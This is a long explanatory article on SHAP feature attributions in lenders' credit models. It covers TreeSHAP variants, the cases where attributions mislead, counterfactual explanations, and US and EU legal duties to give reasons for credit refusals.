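The lender's boosted trees don't need KernelSHAP. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, introduced TreeSHAP, which reads the trees themselves. Suppose that one tree outputs the risk directly. It first checks whether an applicant has missed two or more payments. If not, the risk is 0.10. If so, it checks whether debt is above half of income, and the risk is 0.60 if it is and 0.20 if it isn't. The lender trained it on 100 applicants:

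| Missed payments | Debt | Applicants | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | low | 50 | 0.10 |
| 0 or 1 | high | 10 | 0.10 |
| 2 or more | low | 10 | 0.20 |
| 2 or more | high | 30 | 0.60 |

The average risk is 0.26. An applicant with several missed payments and high debt has a risk of 0.60, so the SHAP values divide the difference of 0.34 among the features.

To find v(S), the original version of TreeSHAP walks down the tree. At a split on a known feature it follows the applicant's branch. At a split on an unknown feature it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training applicants who went each way. If only missed payments are known, it reaches the debt check, where 10 of 40 applicants went to 0.20 and 30 went to 0.60, so the expected risk is 0.50. If only debt is known, it gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.30. The SHAP value of missed payments is then

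½ × (0.50 − 0.26) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.27,

and debt gets the other 0.07.

Repeating the walk for every feature set would take time proportional to T × L × 2^n for T trees with at most L leaves each. TreeSHAP instead walks down each tree once and records the share of feature sets of each size that reaches each leaf, because the Shapley weights depend on set size. This reduces the time to T × L × d², where d is the depth of the deepest tree. For 30 features and trees four levels deep, 2^n is about 1.07 billion, while d² is 16. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth ten, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

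### Two versions that can disagree

This version is called path-dependent. A later version instead uses background data, comparing the applicant with one background row at a time. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* explains why that is fast.

A filled-in row reaches a leaf only if every feature on which only the applicant fits the path comes from the applicant, and every feature on which only the background row fits comes from the background row. That 2022 paper describes the path as behaving like an AND function. A short formula gives the Shapley values for such a rule without listing the sets.

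Our applicant's predicted risk is 0.50 higher than that of the 50 applicants who have neither problem. Missed payments account for 0.30 of that difference and debt for 0.20. The risk is also 0.50 higher than that of the ten applicants who have only high debt, and missed payments account for all of the difference. It is 0.40 higher than that of the ten who have only missed payments, and debt accounts for all of the difference. The other 30 match our applicant, so both features get 0. Averaged over all 100 rows, missed payments get 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.20 and debt gets 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.14.

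The gap from the path-dependent 0.27 and 0.07 is not a rounding error. It can even reverse the ranking if the lender rebuilds the tree to check debt first and missed payments second, with exactly the same risk for every applicant:

| Method | Missed payments | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, missed payments checked first | +0.27 | +0.07 |
| Path-dependent, debt checked first | +0.11 | +0.23 |
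| Background data (marginal), either tree | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Exact conditional, either tree | +0.18 | +0.16 |

Path-dependent TreeSHAP was meant to estimate conditional values, but it uses the correlation between features only where the order of the splits happens to reveal it. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), by researchers at the lender Discover Financial Services, gives a similar example of two trees whose top features differ for at least 27% of the data. The trees score almost equally well on the measures that training algorithms use to choose splits, so either could easily have been the lender's model.

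Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, prove that when features are correlated, path-dependent SHAP values can fail to converge to the marginal ones, however many rows of data the software has. They also note that the boosting libraries XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent version. A lender that switches from XGBoost's SHAP values to those from the separate shap package, computed with background data, could therefore give an applicant different reasons without changing the model.

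The background version depends only on what the model outputs, but it is slower because its running time grows with the number of background rows. Liu and colleagues propose a faster algorithm, FastPD, which processes the background once and reuses the result for every applicant. They explained 8,000 rows against a background of the same 8,000, using a small model of 20 trees. Brute force took 13,722 seconds, TreeSHAP with background data took 295, FastPD took 1.26, and path-dependent TreeSHAP took 0.09.

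This speed makes larger backgrounds practical. Across 96 datasets, Liu and colleagues measured the importance of the components that SHAP values combine (separate effects and interactions), using FastPD with the full background as the reference. The path-dependent method was off by more than 30% on at least one leading component in 33 datasets. FastPD was off by that much in 18 datasets with 50 background rows and in nine with 100. They suggest comparing results from 100 and 200 rows to check whether 100 are enough.

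### Approximators that learn to explain

If a lender's model has no shortcut like TreeSHAP and the lender needs thousands of explanations a day, it can train a second model to produce them. Researchers call this amortised estimation because most of the computation happens during training. FastSHAP, a well-known example that Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a neural network that takes an applicant's row and returns one value per feature in a single pass.

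Training the network doesn't require exact SHAP values. The software picks a past applicant, draws a feature set S using KernelSHAP's weights, and compares v(S) with the average prediction plus the sum of the network's values for the features in S. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. Over many applicants and sets, the network learns to approximate the results of the regression that KernelSHAP runs separately for each person.

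To check the error, the lender should set aside some applicants, compute accurate values for them with a long KernelSHAP run, and compare these with FastSHAP's values. It should look at the largest errors and how often the top reasons match, as well as the average error, because the network may do badly on unusual applicants. A correct total doesn't show that the individual values are accurate, because FastSHAP spreads any leftover difference equally among the features. For boosted trees there is little reason to accept this extra error, since TreeSHAP is already fast.

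Amortisation is more attractive for tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which developers pretrain on large numbers of synthetic tables. The user supplies a table of labelled rows along with the new case, and the model predicts the outcome without any separate fitting. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) presents ShapPFN, which adds a penalty for wrong SHAP values to the pretraining, so the extra computation is not repeated at each use. ShapPFN scored an average ROC-AUC of 0.848, where 1 means that the model ranks every positive case above every negative one and 0.5 is chance. An otherwise similar model trained without the penalty scored the same, and TabPFN v2 scored 0.872. The penalty therefore made almost no difference to predictive performance, though these scores do not measure how accurate the SHAP values are.

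Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN can also estimate a conditional v(S). The software gives TabPFN only the columns in S and has it predict the credit model's score. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* reports that this often beats established methods, particularly when the explained model is smooth. Boosted trees are not smooth, because their output jumps at each threshold. On such models TabPFN did somewhat worse, but it came close to tree-based estimators with far less computation.

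### Log odds and probabilities

A perfectly accurate SHAP value can still mislead if the reader mistakes its unit. As *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) notes, attributions have the units of the model's output, and boosted classifiers usually add up their trees in log odds. Suppose the lender's model has an average log odds of −2.0, which corresponds to a probability of 11.9%, and gives an applicant these SHAP values:

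| Feature | SHAP value (log odds) | Change in probability if added alone to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +1.0 | +15.0 points |
| Debt ratio | +0.8 | +11.2 points |
| Income | −0.2 | −1.9 points |
| Total | +1.6 | +24.3 points |

The log odds add up to −0.4, which is a probability of 40.1%. That is 28.2 points above 11.9%, but the converted values add up to only 24.3 points. A SHAP value of +1.0 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. It raises a risk of 1.8% by 2.9 points and a risk of 50% by 23.1 points. A reviewer who reads "+1.0" as one percentage point, or as a doubling of the risk, will be wrong in most cases.

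The starting value can also be misleading. If the background consists of two people with risks of 2% and 50%, their average risk is 26%, but averaging their log odds and converting the result to a probability gives 12.5%. Labeling this figure "the average applicant's risk" would understate the average by more than half.

The lender could compute SHAP values for the probability, for instance by running KernelSHAP on the model's final output. Those values would add up in percentage points, but the lender could no longer explain each tree separately. Likewise, exact SHAP values for logistic regression are hard to calculate only because of the conversion to a probability. The model's log odds are linear, so the closed form gives their SHAP values directly.

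## Where SHAP values mislead

A lender can draw false conclusions from SHAP values even if it chooses its background data carefully, computes every value exactly and labels the units correctly. A SHAP value is a feature's average contribution to the gap between one score and a baseline. Readers often misread it, for example as proof that the feature mattered or as a guide to what the applicant should change.

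### A decisive feature with a SHAP value of zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with two features, each of which is either 0 or 1:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. Once x1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever x2 is, so x1 seems to be the feature that matters. All four rows are equally likely, which makes the average output 0.75. The expected output is 1 if we know only that x1 = 1, and 1.25 if we know only that x2 = 1. The SHAP values are therefore

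φ_1 = ½ × (1 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1.25) = 0

φ_2 = ½ × (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25.

Here x1 fixes the output but gets a SHAP value of 0, while x2 gets all the credit. Changing the value function doesn't help much. The marginal and conditional values are the same because the features are independent, and a fixed baseline at (0, 0) still gives x1 only half as much as x2 (0.5 versus 1).

In a credit model, a feature can get a nonzero SHAP value even if the model ignores it for that customer. Suppose the model ignores missed payments for new customers and predicts a 40% risk for all of them. For existing customers, it predicts 50% if they have missed payments and 10% if they haven't. If the four groups are equally common, the average risk is 35%, and the SHAP values for a new customer with missed payments are +5 points for missed payments and 0 for being new. A reviewer would conclude that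 the missed payments raised this customer's score, but the score would have been 40% without them.

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), by the same three researchers, proves that there are arbitrarily many such models, including some whose output changes smoothly. The proof doesn't show how often the problem arises in models trained on real data. A SHAP value of exactly zero requires contributions that cancel exactly, which is unlikely, but a value close to zero does not. If the −0.5 in the table were −0.4, x1 would get a SHAP value of −0.0125 and still determine the output by itself.

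### Scores based on logic

Létoffé and colleagues want to define a feature's importance by logic instead of averages. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at the applicant's values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if you drop any feature from it. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. In the example, the only abductive explanation is {x1}, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not.

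Their corrected scores keep Shapley's average over orders but change the value function:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient, and 0 otherwise.

A feature now gets credit only in the orders where adding it makes the set sufficient. x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. Irrelevant features always score zero, and relevant ones always score more than zero.

The researchers first tested a halfway version, which runs ordinary SHAP on a model that outputs 1 for the same class as the case being explained and 0 for any other class. They used six small decision trees that two of them had already published as examples of misleading SHAP values. Ordinary SHAP gave an irrelevant feature a larger absolute value than a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, while the halfway version did so for none. Since the trees were known bad cases, we can infer little from this result about how often SHAP misranks features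 in ordinary models.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) made a broader comparison in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. They compared the rankings from SHAP and from the corrected scores using rank-biased overlap, which here covers the top five features and gives most weight to the first few. On the four datasets where they computed SHAP values exactly, the average overlaps were 0.37, 0.53, 0.70 and 0.84. With these settings, identical rankings score 0.97, or 0.94 on the dataset that averaged 0.84, because it has only four features. The paper's conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools is too strong for at least two of these datasets. On the other seven datasets, the averages ranged from 0.00 to 0.41, but sampling error in those SHAP values may have added to the disagreement.

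*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) helps locate the source of the disagreement. The Banzhaf index averages contributions differently, giving every feature set equal weight. On two datasets, the Shapley and Banzhaf versions of the logic-based score overlapped by 0.97 in every case, while the Shapley version overlapped with SHAP by only 0.10 and 0.13 on average. So the choice of v seems to matter far more than the choice of averaging rule.

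### How far the counterexample goes

The two methods measure different things, so none of these overlaps shows that SHAP is wrong. SHAP divides the shift from the average output among the features, and in the example that shift is 0.25. Learning that x1 = 1 raises the expected output by 0.25 if we know nothing else, and lowers it by 0.25 if we already know that x2 = 1. These two effects average to zero, which is the correct SHAP value for x1.

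The corrected scores also lose information that a lender needs. They are never negative, so they can't show that a high income lowered the risk. They normally add up to 1, so they can't show whether missed payments added two percentage points or twenty. The scores also depend on how close two outputs must be to count as the same. In the example, the outputs 1 and 1.5 differ by 0.5. If the tolerance is below 0.5, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0, but if it is exactly 0.5, either feature is sufficient and each scores 0.5. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* sets the tolerance at 0.5 but treats x2 as irrelevant, which doesn't fit its own formula. The 2026 paper avoids this problem by requiring equal outputs. But almost any change to a feature slightly alters a credit model's output, so under that rule nearly every feature becomes relevant.

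Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the scores is NP-hard, even for some types of model whose ordinary SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time. Their software therefore often checks sufficiency on a sample of rows instead of every possible input, which weakens the guarantee.

A common mistake is to read a SHAP value of zero as proof that a feature had no effect. Shapley's null-player property guarantees that a feature with no effect gets zero, but a feature that gets zero may still have had an effect. An auditor who saw a value of 0 for "new customer" and concluded that the model treated new and existing customers alike would be badly wrong. A simple precaution is to report the range of a feature's contributions next to their average. For x1, a range from −0.25 to +0.25 would have shown the effect immediately.

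### Why SHAP values can't predict the effect of a change

Someone who sees "debt ratio: +0.10" will probably assume that less debt would mean a lower score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference is unsafe. A simple case shows why. Suppose that two models use only the debt ratio, and that nobody in the background data has a ratio between 45% and 55%. The models agree on everyone in the background, where the average risk is 20%, but differ around our applicant, whose ratio is 50%:

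| Debt ratio | Risk under model A | Risk under model B |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 22% | 38% |
| 50% (the applicant) | 30% | 30% |
| 54% | 38% | 22% |

When a model has only one feature, that feature's SHAP value is the applicant's risk minus the average, so it is +0.10 under both models. But paying off some debt would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B.

The theorem generalises this to any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap between the output and the average, which is Shapley's efficiency property. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the same attribution as it would from its own function alone.

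The theorem needs two more assumptions. The background must put some weight on values outside the neighbourhood of the applicant in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with suitable adjustments outside it, as neural networks of moderate size are. The proof uses continuous functions, so it doesn't directly cover boosted trees, whose outputs jump. But trees could easily produce the two models in the table.

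Suppose a user has some rule for deciding, from the attributions alone, whether the risk rises or falls with debt. Let a be the rule's lowest chance of being right across all the models in which risk rises, and b its lowest chance across all those in which it falls. Then

a + b ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 + 0. No rule based on SHAP values can guarantee a total above 1. The same limit applies to judging whether the model responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, which is the kind of inference the theorem rules out.

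Bilodeau and colleagues also examined narrower cases, since SHAP values could be reliable for real models without being reliable for every possible model. For a simple family of one-feature polynomials with random coefficients, they prove that the sign of the attribution is opposite to the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals. For 20 test cases per network, they moved features up and down by as much as 10% of their range and checked whether SHAP values predicted the direction of the response. In almost every experiment, the predictions were close to random guessing. The gradient, which is the slope of the output at the case in question, sometimes did much better on tabular data.

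These experiments did not include boosted trees, and a lender usually knows more than the theorem assumes. If the lender builds the model so that predicted risk never falls as debt rises, it already knows the direction of debt's effect, but from that constraint rather than the SHAP values. Even for a linear formula, the sign of a SHAP value alone is a poor guide to direction, because it can flip with the choice of background data.

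*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to SHAP's dependence on how the model treats people far from the applicant. It changes the value function, replacing the background with small random changes around the applicant's own row and measuring how much the output's variance falls when a feature stays fixed. This makes the attributions local. For a linear model, however, the attribution is minus the squared coefficient times the variance of the random changes, and squaring removes the coefficient's sign. The attribution can therefore show that the score is sensitive to debt, but not whether more debt raises or lowers it.

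Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct remedy, changing the input and running the model again. This can be exact for boosted trees because their output changes only where a tree splits. The lender can therefore score the applicant once in each interval between splits on the debt ratio. A model with 500 trees and 15 splits per tree has 7,500 splits, so testing one feature takes at most 7,501 scores. At a million scores a second, that is less than a hundredth of a second. Changing many features together takes much more computation. In an example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 scores for a 90% chance of detecting that a model is sensitive to small changes.

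### Advice for the applicant

Even a large SHAP value that points in the right direction may be poor advice. Suppose an applicant has missed payments, a short credit history and high debt, while a typical approved applicant has none of these and a risk of 5%. Missed payments add 14 percentage points to the model's risk estimate. A short history adds 12 points by itself but nothing on top of missed payments, because the two overlap. High debt always adds 5 points. The applicant's risk is therefore 5 + 14 + 5 = 24%, above the lender's 20% limit for automatic approval.

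| Feature | SHAP value | Risk if only this feature changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +8 points | 22% | Still goes to a reviewer |
| Short credit history | +6 points | 24% | Still goes to a reviewer |
| High debt | +5 points | 19% | Approved |

Missed payments have the largest SHAP value, but removing them would not change the outcome, because the effect of the short history would grow to replace most of theirs. Reducing the debt would get the loan approved, although debt has the smallest value of the three. Debt is also the only one the applicant can change much before reapplying.

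A counterfactual explanation searches for such a change directly. If x is the applicant's row and f the model, it is the row x′ that

minimises the distance between x and x′, subject to f(x′) ≤ 0.20.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) treats the search for minimal, plausible and actionable explanations as an optimisation problem. An exact solver can guarantee that no smaller change would work. A quick search may miss one, but exact methods can be slow on large models.

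Someone has to define "smallest", however, by deciding, for example, whether cutting the debt ratio by five points is a bigger change than earning another £2,000 a year. The choice of distance measure changes the advice. The search must also exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger. A counterfactual doesn't account for the whole score, so a reviewer who wants to know how the 24% came about still needs something like the SHAP values.

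The logic-based scores work rather well here for explaining what guarantees that the file goes to a reviewer. High debt plus either of the other two features is sufficient, and nothing less is. The corrected scores rank debt first, at 2/3, with 1/6 for each of the others. The logic-based critique of SHAP is therefore more persuasive for decisions with a threshold than for the score itself.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

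Setting an input and rerunning the model shows what causes the model's output, but it doesn't show why people default. Suppose the lender asks for a guarantor only when a loan officer has doubts about an applicant. A guarantor lowers those applicants' default rate from 30% to 24%, while everyone else defaults 5% of the time. The officer's doubts are not in the data, so a model trained on these loans predicts a much higher risk for people with guarantors. If half the borrowers have one, the average risk is 14.5%, and having a guarantor gets a SHAP value of +9.5 points.

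That value accurately describes the model, but it gets the real effect of guarantors backwards, because they reduce defaults by six points among the people who have them. Choosing between marginal and conditional values won't fix this, since the two are identical with a single feature. A counterfactual explanation such as "You would have been approved without a guarantor" has the same weakness. It would be true of the model, but acting on it would make default more likely. To learn what reduces defaults, the lender needs an experiment or a defensible causal analysis of its loans.

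### How interactions disappear into single numbers

Shapley's rule splits the joint effect of two features equally between them, and the resulting numbers don't show that there was a joint effect. Suppose that three models all give a 50% risk to an applicant with missed payments and high debt, and a 10% risk to a baseline person with neither. They differ only on people with one of the two problems:

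| Model | Risk with only one problem | SHAP value of missed payments | SHAP value of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each problem adds 20 points | 30% | +20 points | +20 points |
| Only the combination matters | 10% | +20 points | +20 points |
| Either problem is enough | 50% | +20 points | +20 points |

Although the SHAP values are the same under all three models, an applicant who cleared the debt would drop to 30% under one, drop to 10% under another, and stay at 50% under the third.

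Software can report the interaction separately, and Lundberg and colleagues proposed a way to do this when they introduced TreeSHAP. With only two features, the interaction is the surplus of the pair, as defined earlier, which is 0, +40 and −40 points in the three models. Reporting the interaction is well worth doing when a reviewer suspects that two features overlap. It is less practical as a routine explanation, because 30 features form 435 pairs and some interactions involve three or more features.

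### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Vidal and Ferry describe the Rashomon effect, in which several models can often predict almost equally well while relying on different features. Suppose the debt ratio and the share of income spent on repayments are nearly interchangeable in the lender's data. One model might use only the debt ratio, another only the repayment share, and a third might weight the two equally. All three could score an applicant at 35% against an average of 20%. The marginal SHAP values for the two features would be +15 and 0 percentage points under the first model, 0 and +15 under the second, and +7.5 each under the third.

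*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation. A faithful ranking matches the model, a stable one stays the same across equally good models, and a complete one puts one feature of every pair above the other. (Here "complete" doesn't mean adding up to the right total.) The proof is short, and a computer has checked it. If one good model relies more on the debt ratio and another relies more on the repayment share, a ranking that matches both must change between them, so it isn't stable.

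The paper also derives how unequal the attributions can become for features with correlation ρ. For boosted trees, the ratio of the larger attribution to the smaller is 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 at 0.9. For the lasso, which can drop one feature altogether, the ratio is infinite. Attributions are much more even for random forests, which average many independently grown trees. The formula for boosted trees is only a rough guide, since it needed a correction to fit the paper's experiments.

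A lender can measure how much SHAP explanations vary between equally plausible versions of its model. It can refit the model on resampled loans with different random seeds, keep the versions with similar accuracy, and explain the same applicants against the same background data each time. If the top reason changes for a third of the applicants, the reasons depend heavily on which version the lender happened to deploy.

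This disagreement between models is a problem for some claims but not others. The reasons given for a refusal should describe the model that produced it, even if another model would have produced different reasons. Averaging the attributions over many models would make them more stable but less faithful to the one in use. The disagreement undermines broader claims, such as "debt is the main driver of default among our customers". It could also confuse an applicant who reapplies after the lender has retrained the model and is refused again for different reasons. Vidal and Ferry see an opportunity in the disagreement, because a lender with several equally accurate models can choose among them on other grounds, such as fairness or simplicity.

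The same freedom can be abused. Vidal and Ferry note that explanations can be manipulated, and a model's owner can make a harmful model's attributions look harmless.

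## What people do with SHAP values, and what the law asks for

Applicants who are refused credit seldom see SHAP values. They get a short list of reasons, such as "missed payments" and "high debt", which the lender derives from those values. Making that list involves several choices that Shapley's theorem does not settle, and both American and European law set requirements for the result.

### From SHAP values to a list of reasons

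Take the applicant with a 24% risk of default, whose SHAP values were +10 points for missed payments, +8 for debt and −2 for income. The model might read several columns for each of these:

| Column | SHAP value (points) |
|---|---|
| Debt ratio | +7 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | +6 |
| Months since the last missed payment | +4 |
| Share of card limit in use | +3 |
| Card limit | −2 |
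| Income | −2 |

The lender first groups the columns that describe the same problem and adds up their values. The two columns on missed payments total +10 and the three on debt total +8, so missed payments rank first, even though the debt ratio is the highest single column. The lender then drops income, because something that lowered the risk can't be a reason for refusal. Grouping has to come before dropping, because if the lender dropped the card limit first, debt would total +10 and tie with missed payments.

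Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, keep card balance, limit and utilisation (balance divided by limit) together for another reason. Changing one alone would produce a record that no applicant could have. Software can avoid this by treating the group as a single player, but the group's value can then differ from the sum of its members' SHAP values. In the earlier three-feature loan example, debt and missed payments would get 33.5 points as one player, while their separate values add up to 33.

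The last step is to put the reasons into words. A lender can fairly translate a positive SHAP value for debt as "Your debt counted against you", but not as "With less debt you would have got the loan", because SHAP values don't show how the decision would change if the debt were lower.

The comparison group can alter the list too. Here is the same applicant against three backgrounds:

| Compared with | Average risk | Missed payments | Debt | Income | Reasons, in order |
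|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 8% | +10 | +8 | −2 | Missed payments, debt |
| All approved applicants | 3% | +11 | +9 | +1 | Missed payments, debt, income |
| Approved applicants just under the 20% limit | 19% | +1 | +6 | −2 | Debt, missed payments |

This applicant earns more than the average applicant but less than the average approved one, so income becomes a reason in the second row. In the third row, most of the people just under the limit have also missed payments, and debt sets this applicant apart from them.

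Sudjianto and Burakov found a similar reversal in simulated credit records. Their applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. Delinquency explained the largest part of the gap in scores when they compared the applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. Credit use became the leading reason when they kept the same model and applicant but switched the comparison to passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, who used 27% of their credit on average.

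They also distinguish a reason for a score from evidence about default. Suppose that 10% of people with otherwise identical records default, and that learning an applicant's card use raises the figure to 20%. The odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25, which measures how much the card data add to what the lender already knew. If two columns record the same delinquency, neither adds anything once the other is known, but the model may rely heavily on both. A refusal letter has to explain the score, so it should still name the delinquency.

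### The American duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require an American lender that turns down an application to either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that both the wording and the purpose of these rules require the reasons to reflect the real basis of the model's decision.

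In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that they owed applicants precise reasons even if they used a black-box model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *CFPB Circular 2022-03*. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of sample forms for giving those reasons. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The withdrawal did not amend the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific reasons.

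A SHAP ranking could probably satisfy this requirement. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the official interpretations of Regulation B describe several ways to select reasons, including comparing the applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score (the third row of the table above) or with all applicants (the first row). *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes selecting reasons with Baseline Shapley, the fixed-baseline version. But if both comparisons are acceptable, a lender can choose between two lists that put different reasons first, and the applicant will not know.

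It is also unsettled how anyone should check that a list is faithful. Shanklin and colleagues show that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The applicant from the previous section whose missed payments and short credit history overlapped is a good illustration. That person's risk was 24%, compared with 5% for a typical approved applicant. Suppose that the lender may name only one reason:

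| Reason named | Risk with only this problem | Risk with this problem removed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 19% | 22% |
| High debt | 10% | 19% |

One test, sufficiency, measures how much of the score the named reason can produce by itself, and it favours missed payments. Another, comprehensiveness, measures how far the score falls without the named reason, and it favours debt. Shanklin and colleagues also examine an American bank's proposed procedure for ranking possible notices of a fixed length by their average Baseline Shapley contribution. They conclude that the legal setting justifies some of the bank's choices but doesn't settle others.

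Regulation B requires the reasons to relate to the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and a reviewer made the decision on our applicant. If the reviewer refused because the applicant had no doctor's letter to excuse the missed payments, a list drawn only from the SHAP values would leave out a principal reason.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

The leading European ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good.

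She relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court held that this is a genuine right to an explanation. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and can contest the result. A court-appointed expert in Vienna had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the formula and the value it assigned to each factor. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National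 law may not automatically exempt all trade secrets.

A list of reasons from SHAP would meet part of this standard, because it is short and tells the applicant which data weighed most. It would not describe the procedure, so the lender would have to add that it trained the model on past loans and approves automatically up to a risk of 20%. The Court also said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which SHAP can't supply. The ruling does not require this kind of explanation, and it does not settle whether a ranked list without one would be enough.

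The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it plainly covers applicants whom the lender refuses automatically, at a risk of 80% or more. It is less clear whether it covers our applicant, whose file went to a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the firm receiving it draws strongly on it. It is harder to say how far that reasoning applies when one lender both produces the score and reviews the file.

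Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids this difficulty. In the European Commission's *Article 86* text, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, the right to an explanation covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk AI system, including those used for credit scoring of individuals. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

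SHAP values alone would not satisfy Article 86, which requires an explanation of the decision, because they explain only the score. The lender would have to explain that the file went to a reviewer because the score was 24%, how the reviewer assessed the file, and why the reviewer refused the application. The SHAP reasons would be useful as part of that explanation.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it isn't settled where the GDPR's right ends. In its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European consumers' federation, accepts that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right does. BEUC argues that the Court's account of "meaningful" should also apply to Article 86 and asks the EU for guidelines. It also wants companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request, which the Article's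 text does not require. These are an advocacy group's proposals, but BEUC is right that a company can't easily tell from the Article how much detail it must give.

### Do SHAP values help reviewers?

A reviewer needs an explanation that improves a decision still to be made. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SHAP values do this. In the study, 37 people completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets, covering card fraud, two kinds of credit risk, income and risk in pregnancy. Five of the seven researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and the study used its real card transactions.

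For each case, participants saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values in either direction, and short sentences generated from them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". They judged the case as risk or no risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. The researchers kept the same chart format but randomly varied how the software filled in missing features, using eight variants and a control condition with no explanation. The results below are odds ratios, adjusted for factors such as the difficulty of the case. An odds ratio of 1 means the same as no explanation for accuracy and confidence, and the same as the average explanation for clarity.

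| Source of the missing values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Background rows (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Cases altered to get a different output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
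| Cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the eight reliably improved accuracy. Three of them multiplied the odds of reporting higher confidence by about 1.5. For example, if people felt strongly confident in 40% of cases without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise that to 50%.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call this a severe risk of automation bias. It is a warning sign, but the study didn't show that explanations made people accept more wrong scores, since accuracy didn't clearly fall either. The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. Judging by its standard error, the best one, 1.19, is compatible with anything from about 0.8 to 1.7, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Participants did much worse on cases where the model was further from the truth. They may have followed the score, or those cases may have been hard for people too.

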